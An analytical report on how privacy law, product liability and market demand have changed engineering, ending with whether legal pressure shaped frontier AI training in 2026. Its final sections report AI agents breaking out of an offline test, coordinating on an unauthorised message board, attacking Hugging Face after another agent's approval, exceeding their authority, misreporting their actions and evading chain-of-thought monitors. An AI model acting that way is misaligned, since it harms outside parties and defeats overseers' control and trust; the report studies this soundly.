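There are no official figures on what GDPR cost companies. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) collects estimates from surveys. The International Association of Privacy Professionals and the consultancy EY found an average of $3 million per company. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, reported $5.5 million in 2017 and $13.2 million in 2019, and Accenture, another consultancy, put the cost at $70 million for the largest companies. Privacy professionals and consultants make money from this spending, so they had some reason to overstate it. Staff accounted for between a fifth and a half of the cost, followed by technology.

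Demirer and colleagues also used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to measure how companies responded to the GDPR. They studied 37,304 firms that kept their data only in Europe or only in the US, and tracked how the gap between similar firms in the two groups changed once the GDPR applied. Two years later, European firms were storing 26% less data and using 15% less computing power, relative to American firms. These estimates assume that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

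No policy document could have produced that drop in stored data, but storing less is the simplest way to comply and requires no new technology. The records cover only data volumes, so it is unclear from them how many firms also rebuilt their software. The gap opened only when the law took effect, which is consistent with a Ponemon survey in which just 10% of companies expected to comply ahead of the deadline.

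By the study's estimate, the GDPR made data about 22% more expensive to hold. Data is a small part of what firms spend, so total production costs rose by only about 0.6% for software firms and less than 0.2% in services and manufacturing. The total cost across the EU came to €18.1 billion a year, but a typical firm had little reason to pay much for better privacy technology.

Some companies may have left the market instead. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the apps and halved the arrival of new ones. Apps also became less intrusive, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the Play Store study has no control group,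 so it probably overstates the exits, since Google also removes apps for its own reasons.

The best evidence on enforcement comes from websites, which load advertising, analytics and other services from outside vendors. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) followed more than 27,000 popular sites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites cut their use of vendors by 15% for EU visitors, and sites that risked larger penalties cut more. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, but it persisted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators examined most closely. Companies seem to keep such changes mainly where they expect regulators to check.

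The sites were also more likely to keep their biggest vendors, which made the vendor market 17% more concentrated and raised the relative shares of Google and Facebook. If AI rules work the same way, regulated buyers may settle on the largest developers without asking them for anything new. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 sites for 18 months and found some support for the Brussels effect. Even sites with audiences outside the EU, which the law didn't bind, reduced their connections to vendors.

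### Cookie banners

Websites generally need a visitor's consent before they store tracking cookies, small files used to recognise a returning browser. Martin Degeling and colleagues checked 6,579 popular European sites in 2018. After the GDPR took effect, 62% of them showed a cookie notice, up from 46% in January.

Most of these banners did not do what the law required. In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined the five most common consent tools on popular British sites. Only 11.8% of the sites met three minimal conditions: visitors had to agree explicitly, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no box could be ticked in advance. Dino Bollinger and colleagues (2022) found that, of nearly 30,000 sites, about 21% created cookies even when the visitor had refused them.

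This is symbolic compliance of the kind Edelman found among employers, and it was profitable. In a small experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, removing the refusal button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, so a site that fixed its banner would have lost advertising income.

Regulators got a better design when they asked for something specific. In January 2022 the French data protection authority, CNIL, announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. It gave both companies three months to make refusing as easy as accepting. That April Google introduced a "Reject all" button in Europe, and said it had needed to re-engineer the way cookies worked on its sites. An inspector could check compliance by counting clicks, and Google could make the change itself because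 it controlled both the button and the software behind it.

### Deletion software and Meta's privacy programme

The largest companies had to do more engineering because they couldn't delete personal data or limit its use until they found it. Deleting a photo from a social network also means deleting its comments, tags and copies. In 2020 Facebook's engineers described DELF, a system in which programmers declare how each type of data should be deleted, and software checks the declarations and carries out the deletions.

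Tracking how the company used data was harder. In a 2021 document that the news site Motherboard published in 2022, Facebook engineers compared the problem to pouring ink into a lake and then trying to get it back into the bottle. The company, now called Meta, has since built data lineage software, which traces data from the form where a user enters it through the programs and tables that reuse it. Another system checks whether a running program may use the data for its current purpose.

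An American order probably had as much influence on this work as the GDPR did. In 2019 Facebook accepted a $5 billion penalty and a 20-year order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The order requires the company to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product and to let an independent assessor examine the programme. In January 2025 Meta said it had invested more than $8 billion in privacy since 2019 and had more than 3,000 people working mainly on it. The $8 billion equals nearly 5% of the roughly $174 billion Meta reported spending on research and development from 2019 to 2024.

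The $8 billion is Meta's own figure, and the company hasn't said how much of it went to engineers rather than lawyers and reviewers. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied, and said the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the programme. In 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews. Automation would make the reviews cheaper and perhaps closer to a formality. The lineage software is stronger evidence of engineering change. Meta built it under an order that named the company, lasted for years and required outside checks.

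### Removing one person from a trained model

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their data erased in certain circumstances. Deleting a record from a database doesn't remove it from a model already trained on it. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang proposed "machine unlearning" in 2015, before the GDPR was law, and many later papers cite the right to erasure as a reason for studying unlearning.

Retraining the model without the person's data removes its influence exactly, but takes about as much computation as the original training. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) reduced that computation by dividing the data into shards, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers. With 20 shards, removing one person whose data sits in a single shard means retraining one of the 20 models. If 50 such people ask at once and their data is scattered at random, about 92% of the models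 (1 − 0.95^50) are expected to need retraining. The method also suits frontier developers poorly, because one large language model is far more capable than 20 small ones trained separately.

Other researchers adjust a finished model until it behaves as if it had never seen the data. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft used about an hour of computing on one chip to make a small Llama model lose most of its familiarity with Harry Potter. Later tests suggest that such methods often hide knowledge without removing it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models treated with some leading methods kept 21% of what they were supposed to forget. After the researchers rounded the models' weights to four bits, a routine way to save memory, the models kept 83%.

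No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it uses unlearning to meet erasure requests in a deployed model. OpenAI has used blocking. According to a 2024 complaint by the Austrian privacy group noyb, a public figure objected that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for him, and OpenAI said it could block answers to prompts containing his name but couldn't correct the date. Developers can also leave a person's data out of the next training run, which costs much less than perfecting unlearning because they replace their models every year or so.

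So far the legal duty has led to research on unlearning and some filters, but regulators could give developers more reason to act by ordering them to delete models. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said those authorities could order a developer to delete a model it had trained unlawfully. A developer facing that order for a flagship model would have a strong reason to pay for unlearning that works.

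### Radiation scanners

Safer medical scanner designs followed a scandal. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT scans, which combine many X-rays into a detailed image. The hospital had set up its scanner incorrectly. Over the next two years, The New York Times ran more than 20 articles on medical radiation.

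Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, compared patents from 2005 to 2015 in eight categories for reducing radiation risk with those in 132 categories covering other features of radiation scanners. After 2010, the safety categories averaged 1.78 more patents a year than the 1.63 expected from the trend in the others, an increase of about 110%. Some companies may have moved money to safety from other features, which would exaggerate the contrast. With other medical devices as the comparison, the increase was between 36% and 87%. Applications to the FDA for new radiation devices also rose by about 30%.

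The scandal did not change the liability rules. Congress held a hearing but passed no law, and the FDA found that the manufacturers had broken none of its rules. Hospitals and patients became more worried, clinics replaced their CT scanners sooner, and manufacturers saw a market. This resembles the buyer route, with publicity creating the demand that advocates expect law to create.

Some of the fixes were easy, such as alerts when a dose was too high. A more radical one used a long-shelved method of constructing images, which allowed much lower doses but was slower and gave poorer images. The 2021 version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* reports that large established manufacturers were significantly more likely than smaller ones to adopt that fix. The extra patenting took time to appear, and the yearly difference became statistically significant only in 2013.

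### Implant materials

Liability had the opposite effect on medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and could afford to pay. Other suppliers saw the risk and stopped selling materials for all kinds of implants, including ones that worked well.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, excluding jaw and breast implants, which were at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell relative to implant patenting by foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere, so weaker demand for implants is unlikely to explain the result. The suppliers' patenting on polymers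 did not fall, because implants were a very small part of their business.

In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant. Patenting began to recover four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo didn't try to measure how much the exemption contributed.

They suggest that AI could follow the same path, because a large supplier may leave a market when harm is hard to predict and its customers are small companies likely to go bankrupt. A frontier developer that sells the same model to programmers and medical start-ups is in a similar position to DuPont. If it earns $2 million a year from the start-ups and expects $5 million in claims over their products, it will do better to ban medical uses unless retraining can reduce those claims cheaply. The implant precedent therefore counts against making developers liable for everything their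 customers build, though developers can change their model's behaviour and DuPont had no say in the design of a jaw implant.

### Moderate and heavy liability

W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) studied large American manufacturers in the 1980s and measured their liability exposure by what they spent on liability insurance. At low to moderate levels, companies with higher liability costs did more research relative to their sales and introduced more products. At very high levels, the relationship reversed. At the average level, liability raised research relative to sales by about 15%. The study compares companies at one point in time, so it is weaker evidence of causation than the before-and-after studies.

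Galasso and Luo later found evidence closer to the buyer route. When American states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims, patenting of medical devices fell. Apparently, doctors who face lawsuits want safer equipment, and manufacturers respond by developing it.

Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves have mixed effects. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) covers 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. A company facing mass litigation over a type of device was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new one of that type in a given year. Such litigation lasts about seven years on average, and applications recovered about two years after it ended. Companies filed more safety patents during the lawsuits, and the devices they introduced were associated with fewer reports of death and injury. Galasso and Luo think some companies delayed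 redesigns because claimants could use them as evidence that the old design was defective.

The same study found that reports of device malfunctions and injuries made lawsuits more likely when they were in the FDA's public database, but not when they were in one that the public couldn't search. From 1999 to 2019 the FDA let manufacturers of about 100 types of device file some reports in the hidden database, which received 5.8 million.

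### What separated the cases

Legal and public shocks seem to have changed engineering when four conditions held. First, the harm could be measured or predicted. Hospitals can check a radiation dose, but material suppliers could not predict how jaw implants would fail. Second, a workable technique existed. Scanner makers could revive one they had shelved, whereas researchers have yet to find an unlearning method that a frontier developer could rely on. Third, the company held responsible could change the product. CNIL fined the company that controlled the cookie button, but the jaw patients sued a company that could only stop selling. Fourth, companies could not easily appear to comply without doing so. Cookie banners let thousands of websites look compliant, whereas it is easy to check whether a scanner's alert goes off.

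These conditions come from a handful of cases, so they are a rough guide. They also aren't strictly necessary, because European firms cut their stored data even though the law was vague and the harm it addressed wasn't measurable. They could do so because the fix was to keep less data.

The table applies the conditions to the main AI duties.

| Duty | Can outsiders measure the harm? | Is there a known fix? | Does the duty fall on whoever can fix the model? | Is there a cheaper substitute for changing the model? |
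|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in high-risk systems | Yes, a log is missing or present | Yes | The model needs no fix | Yes, the log itself |
| Robustness of high-risk systems | Not until a standard sets a test | Partly | Rarely, since many providers rent the model | Yes, filters and test reports |
| European liability for defective software | Yes, for injuries and damaged property | Partly | Sometimes, as maker of a component | Partly, since confirmation screens help but warnings may not |
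| Lawsuits over chatbot conversations | Partly, from saved transcripts | Yes, retraining improved responses | Yes | Partly, through age checks and parental controls |
| US supervision of banks' agents | Partly, by counting wrong payments | Partly | No | Yes, spending caps and written policies |
| Explaining automated decisions | Hardly, because false reasons are hard to detect | Not for language models | No | Yes, a simple scoring formula |

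The chatbot lawsuits come closest to the scanner case. OpenAI retrained its model while they were under way, though it had begun that work before the Raine suit. The bank rules do badly mainly because the developer doesn't answer to the examiner.

Some of these scores could change, for instance if a European robustness standard set a measured pass rate. The unpredictability of harm is harder to fix. If developers can't estimate what agents will cost them in claims, heavier liability might lead them to withdraw, as some polymer suppliers did, before it leads them to build a better model.

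## How large the demand is beside frontier developers' revenue

A developer's current revenue partly determines whether the money that legal duties bring in is enough to change how it trains its models. Revenue is fairly easy to find, but any estimate of the money from legal duties rests partly on guesses.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

AI companies usually quote annualised revenue, or run rate, which projects recent sales over a whole year. OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article. The figure had hardly moved in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's forecast. OpenAI's finance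 chief, Sarah Friar, has said publicly that the run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September.

Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October in a filing for its share sale, up from about $71 billion a month earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Neither run rate is audited, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently.

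| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate | About $50 billion (end of November, unnamed sources) | About $81 billion (31 October, company filing) |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | About $10 billion (unnamed source) | About $17 billion |
| Revenue in 2025 | $13 billion | $4.59 billion |
| Spending commitments, mostly for computing | About $750 billion by the end of the decade | $900.9 billion, about half of it by the end of 2030 |

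Computing is the largest expense. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on it, including infrastructure, in the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*, 2026). OpenAI spent $34 billion in total in 2025 (Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026). It expects cash losses of $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 (CNA, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, 2026).

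Computing plans also change by more than the likely legal costs. OpenAI told investors in February that its computing bill would be around $600 billion, and a July presentation put it at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the 12 months after September.

### Meta's settlement as a scale for liability

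The chatbot cases have produced no damages awards yet, so the best guide to how large a payment could be is a social media settlement. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle states' claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and had misled the public about the risks. Meta would pay over ten years if the court approves the deal, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*.

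About $12.7 billion of Meta's settlement would go to the participating states. According to de Andres and Alacaci (2026), in *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B to settle social media addiction*, the other $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar measures and making their own payments. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gives a lower maximum and counts one state fewer than Arab News does.

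The $942 million also reported in the press comes from New Mexico's separate case against Meta, which is not part of the settlement. A jury there imposed $375 million in penalties, and in August a judge ordered another $567 million, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida also stayed out of the settlement because its attorney general thought the terms were too easy on Meta. If Meta pays the settlement's maximum and the full New Mexico amount, the total is about $18.9 billion.

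Spread over ten years, the $18 billion is $1.8 billion a year, about 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta's shares rose about 1% on the day. The product changes it promised could cost it more than the cash, because they include a two-hour daily limit for teenagers that only a parent can lift, and advertisers pay for time people spend on the apps.

The same $1.8 billion a year would be 3.6% of OpenAI's run rate. If OpenAI paid the same share of revenue as Meta, it would owe about $450 million a year. OpenAI could afford either, since it said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Nine states have sued OpenAI so far, while 52 attorneys general, including those of US territories, eventually joined the case against Meta. But Newsroom America reports that 42 states are investigating OpenAI.

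Insurers that specialise in AI think the largest AI companies may face liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to an earlier Hindustan Times article, though these insurers have a commercial interest in high estimates because they sell cover for such risks. A liability of $100 billion spread over ten years would cost $10 billion a year, about 8% of the two developers' combined revenue run rate.

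### A rough total

The table gives low and high guesses for a year's costs, treating a euro as a dollar.

| Cost | Low | High | Who mostly gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and guardrail software | $0.3 billion | $2.8 billion | Tool makers |
| Premiums for AI insurance | $0.05 billion | $0.5 billion | Insurers |
| EU high-risk compliance | $0.1 billion | $3 billion | Staff, consultants, auditors |
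| Fines | nothing | $1 billion | Governments |
| Damages and settlements | nothing | $2 billion | Claimants and their lawyers |
| Total | about $0.5 billion | about $9 billion | |

The software figures are Gartner's August forecasts for governance platforms alone and for all AI security. Insurance has no reliable public total, so the low figure is based on an assumed 1,000 policies at $50,000 each and the high figure on 5,000 at $100,000 each.

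The number of high-risk systems is the weakest input to the EU compliance estimate. The low figure assumes 10,000 systems at €9,000 each, the bottom of the Commission's cost estimate. The high figure assumes 100,000 systems at €29,277 each, the cost given in the study the Commission ordered. The duties on high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. The high figure for fines equals one maximum penalty, 3% of turnover, on a company with a turnover of $33 billion. The high figure for damages assumes that one developer reaches a settlement about as large as Meta's.

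OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined revenue run rate of about $131 billion, and the estimated total is between 0.3% and 7% of that. In October alone, Anthropic's run rate grew by more than the high estimate. The high estimate counts some money twice, because compliance budgets include software, and it also covers ordinary security tools. But the table leaves out contract lawyers and the staff at American banks who test models.

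Very little of this money could go to developers for better-trained models. If they received the 37% of compliance costs that the Commission's study allotted to robustness and accuracy, plus a tenth of the software spending, the total in the high case would be about $1.4 billion, or 1% of the combined run rate. This estimate is generous because part of the robustness cost is for testing and documentation.

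Developers might have to pay up to $3 billion in fines and damages as defendants, though other companies would probably pay most of the fines. The remaining $5 billion or so goes to tool makers, insurers, consultants and auditors.

### A $50 million contract with a condition

These totals leave out the sales a developer loses when it can't meet a legal requirement. Suppose a bank would pay $50 million a year for a model, but only if its auditors can reconstruct every action an agent takes, including which model version took it. Building that feature costs the developer $1 million. A forecast of compliance spending would include at most the $1 million, but without the feature the developer could lose $50 million a year in sales.

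If costs take 55% of the revenue, the share Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure, the contract leaves $22.5 million. The feature pays for itself in a year if it raises the developer's chance of winning the contract by more than about 4.4 percentage points ($1 million ÷ $22.5 million). The threshold may be lower, because some of that 55% goes to training new models, and an extra customer doesn't add to that cost.

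Changing how the model is trained costs more. Suppose the bank instead wants an agent that exceeds its authority half as often, and the training costs $50 million. Three contracts like the bank's would cover that if the developer were certain to win them with the improvement and lose them without it. If the improvement raised its chance of winning each contract by 20 percentage points, the developer would need to compete for 12 to expect to cover the cost.

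The size of the effect depends on whether the bank would refuse to buy a product that doesn't meet its requirements. Most American banks treated Copilot as a productivity tool when they couldn't validate it, so some requirements are negotiable. An auditability feature also stops winning contracts once every developer offers it, though a developer that dropped it would then lose contracts. Universal adoption would still make AI more auditable, but it wouldn't give developers a reason to do more than auditors ask.

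A bank can usually decide task by task whether to use a model, instead of making one yes-or-no decision on $50 million. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that most of what customers spend with Anthropic depends on how much they use its models. A bank can let a model sort emails and keep it away from payments. Barclays already uses Claude to process about 120,000 client emails a day, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work*.

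A legal requirement may therefore affect how widely a bank uses a model more than whether it signs a contract at all. This could still cost Anthropic a lot of revenue, because much of its growth comes from existing customers using its model for more work. Its prospectus reports that a group of customers now spends about $900 for every $100 it spent a year earlier.

### How much revenue comes from regulated buyers

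Neither company publishes the share of its revenue that comes from regulated industries. Anthropic came closest in May 2026, when it said that 40% of its 50 largest customers were financial institutions and that finance was its second-largest industry by business revenue, after technology, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic launches slew of AI finance tools*.

That 40% is a share of customers, not of spending. If the 20 institutions paid $50 million a year each, they would provide about 1% of Anthropic's current run rate, and at $500 million each they would provide 12%. Anthropic's five biggest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* attributes close to a quarter of Anthropic's revenue to two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Two customers of that size probably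 have more influence over what Anthropic trains than any bank does.

Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) attributes about 80% of Anthropic's revenue to business clients. Finance ranks second by revenue, so it can make up at most half of that share, or 40% of the total, and could be much less. There is no comparable figure for health care, or for OpenAI, which probably earns more from consumers.

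A reasonable guess is that banks, insurers, health care and other regulated buyers provide 10% to 30% of Anthropic's revenue and 5% to 15% of OpenAI's. That comes to $11 billion to $32 billion a year, or 8% to 24% of the combined run rate. The true figure could lie outside this range, and could be higher if many regulated companies reach the models through software vendors, whose payments would count as technology revenue.

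If legal requirements for control or records determined a tenth of those purchases, $1 billion to $3 billion a year would depend on them. If they determined half, the figure would be $5 billion to $16 billion, far more than the $1.4 billion of compliance spending that might reach developers directly. The size of the demand therefore depends mostly on how often such requirements determine a purchase, and there is little public evidence on that.

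The limited evidence mostly concerns data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to data-retention problems with its Fable model, along with less popular models and a strong rival from OpenAI. The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reports that many companies are wary of trusting the large developers. A developer can meet both concerns by changing how it stores data and what its contracts promise, without training the model differently.

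Some sales material mentions auditability. Anthropic's *Claude for financial services* quotes Dun & Bradstreet, the company in the Austrian credit case, promising "deterministic, auditable outcomes". But Dun & Bradstreet is selling its own business records there, and the quotation shows only that it expects the phrase to appeal to banks.

### What buyers rank first

Surveys of business buyers mostly cover cost and results. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that 40% had cut costs by less than 10% with AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). PYMNTS, which publishes news and research on payments, found that 85% of financial firms planned to spend more on AI. Neither result shows why a company chooses one model over another.

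In 2024 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers about why their companies changed models. Security and safety came first at 46%, just ahead of price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%). The gaps are too small to mean much, and "security and safety" could refer to either keeping customer data private or keeping an agent within its limits.

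A smaller Menlo survey in 2025 found that only 11% of companies had switched developers in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing developer. If regulated buyers behave the same way, a developer with a less controllable model will keep most of them for some time.

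## Whether legal pressure has changed what frontier developers train

Customers who rarely switch put little pressure on a developer. If the law has changed training, the evidence is therefore more likely to be in developers' system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), model specifications and training papers, which usually give a reason for each change. A bank with an AI agent would care most about whether training has taught the model to put the bank's instructions above text from strangers, stay within its authority, and admit what it doesn't know.

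### Whose instructions come first

A language model receives a bank's instructions, a customer's message and a stranger's invoice as one stream of text. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rank these sources by priority. They generated examples in which lower-ranked text contradicted higher-ranked instructions, and trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. Its resistance to attempts to extract its hidden instructions improved by up to 63%.

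OpenAI has since used reinforcement learning, which strengthens the responses that score well. In 2026 it trained a small model this way on a set of conflicting instructions called IH-Challenge, and the model's average score on 16 tests rose from 84% to 94%. OpenAI presents this work as a way to make models easier to steer on safety and harder to fool with prompt injections. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its flagship GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injections significantly better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the overview gives no figure.

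Anthropic gives a reason based on ordinary commercial demand from buyers. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it wrote that businesses need confidence that Claude will follow their legitimate restrictions before they can build products on it.

The dates also suggest that the law was not the original cause. Wallace's paper came out before the EU AI Act entered into force. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) listed instruction hierarchy and factual errors among its regular safety tests in May 2025, three months before the Raine family sued.

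### Staying within scope

OpenAI expanded its training on staying within scope after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes graders, which are programs that score a model's work during training. These graders assess how the model completed a task as well as whether it did, and they reward it for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. New training exercises give the model a long task, then tempt it with exposed passwords or persuasive messages from other agents.

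The latest results disagree about whether this worked.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test: went beyond the authorised target on a hard or impossible task | 48% | 0% |
| UK AI Security Institute's simulation: completed an attack on other people's software that nobody had requested | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and the second from Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI modelled its test on the July attack, so the 0% score may mainly show that OpenAI fixed a failure it already knew about. The institute used a different temptation and switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards, and some of the behaviour may have occurred because Astra recognised that it was in a simulation. Even so, Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and did it anyway. In a third test,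 OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

OpenAI gives both a safety reason and a product reason for this training. It calls alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour, and it tells customers that they can delegate tasks to Astra with greater confidence.

### Admitting uncertainty

In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued that models make things up partly because most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. They proposed giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. A model then gains on average by answering only if its chance of being right is greater than t. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses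 3 points.

On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its older o4-mini model was right 24% of the time and wrong 75%. A small version of GPT-5 was right 22% of the time and wrong 26%, and declined to answer the rest. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have picked o4-mini, which was wrong almost three times as often. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and declining scores zero, the GPT-5 version averages −0.56 per question and o4-mini averages −2.01. The argument for penalizing wrong answers concerned statistics and test design, not legal duties.

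After the July attack, OpenAI applied the same idea to what agents report about their work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists training models to be more honest about their "actions, capabilities, uncertainty, and potential failures". It says many of these methods were in development well before the attack.

Astra is harder to audit than Sol in one respect. Developers monitor agents partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released the model anyway and added monitoring whenever customers' agents use tools. If legal demand for auditability were strong, it should have made this decline difficult to accept.

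### What the agents did in July

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work offline and mostly alone, but they found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. Some then broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test.

OpenAI found that earlier training runs had encouraged this by rewarding agents for cheating, and that agents rarely gave up on a task. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. One agent recognised that an attack on Hugging Face was outside its instructions and paused. Another agent with no authority over it posted an approval and a deadline, and the first agent went ahead. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the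 company concluded the attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

Safeguards outside the model could still have provided much of the protection. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it puts around ChatGPT made a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Its current monitoring would also have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI nevertheless changed its training as well as its systems.

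### Why OpenAI stopped training

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision | Legal event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Announces that it paused some training for two weeks | Lawsuits over chatbot conversations already under way |
| 28 August | Restarts its largest planned training run | |
| September | | California opens an investigation into the attack, then issues a subpoena |
| 20 September | Stops training its most capable models after an agent slips past network limits | |
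| 28 September | Confirms it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 1 October | Resumes training, without internet access | |
| 14 October | | Eight states sue |
| 16 November | | California sues over the July attack |
| 17 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra | |

Security and safety concerns best explain the August pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes it to the attack and to early evidence that Astra might cross the highest cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's own safety framework. It mentions no lawsuit, regulator or customer. The agents had also taken over part of OpenAI's own research systems, which was reason enough to pause even without the threat of a lawsuit. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* dates California's investigation to September, after the pause.

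The precautions were also expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a workload increases its computing needs by about 20%. Experts told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

However, a company can act because it expects a lawsuit, even if no one has sued it yet. Stewarts notes that showing an agent has "gone rogue" is unlikely to trigger a developer's liability cover unless the developer failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to the breach. After July, OpenAI would have found it much harder to defend a claim over a similar attack by agents with the same safeguards. Its lawyers could therefore have recommended the same pause as its security staff, and a public statement wouldn't reveal their advice.

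It is harder to explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes exceeded its authority without checking back and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Business customers would dislike both faults, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. But customers also want agents that finish the job, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 had become better at that. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance persistence against staying in scope. Demand from ordinary customers may therefore have contributed to the problem as well as given OpenAI a reason to fix it.

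Legal pressure had also increased by late September. California was investigating, and OpenAI had told The New York Times that its agents had targeted US government websites. If OpenAI had released a model that its own tests had shown to be deceptive, claimants could have quoted those tests against it. Reputation could explain the decision to cancel the release equally well, since another incident during a funding round at a valuation of more than $1 trillion would have been costly. Whatever prompted the decision, it affected training, since OpenAI planned to fix the model with reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

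Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI promoted the model's ability to produce documents that follow the user's directions more closely, so OpenAI was using a kind of obedience as a selling point.

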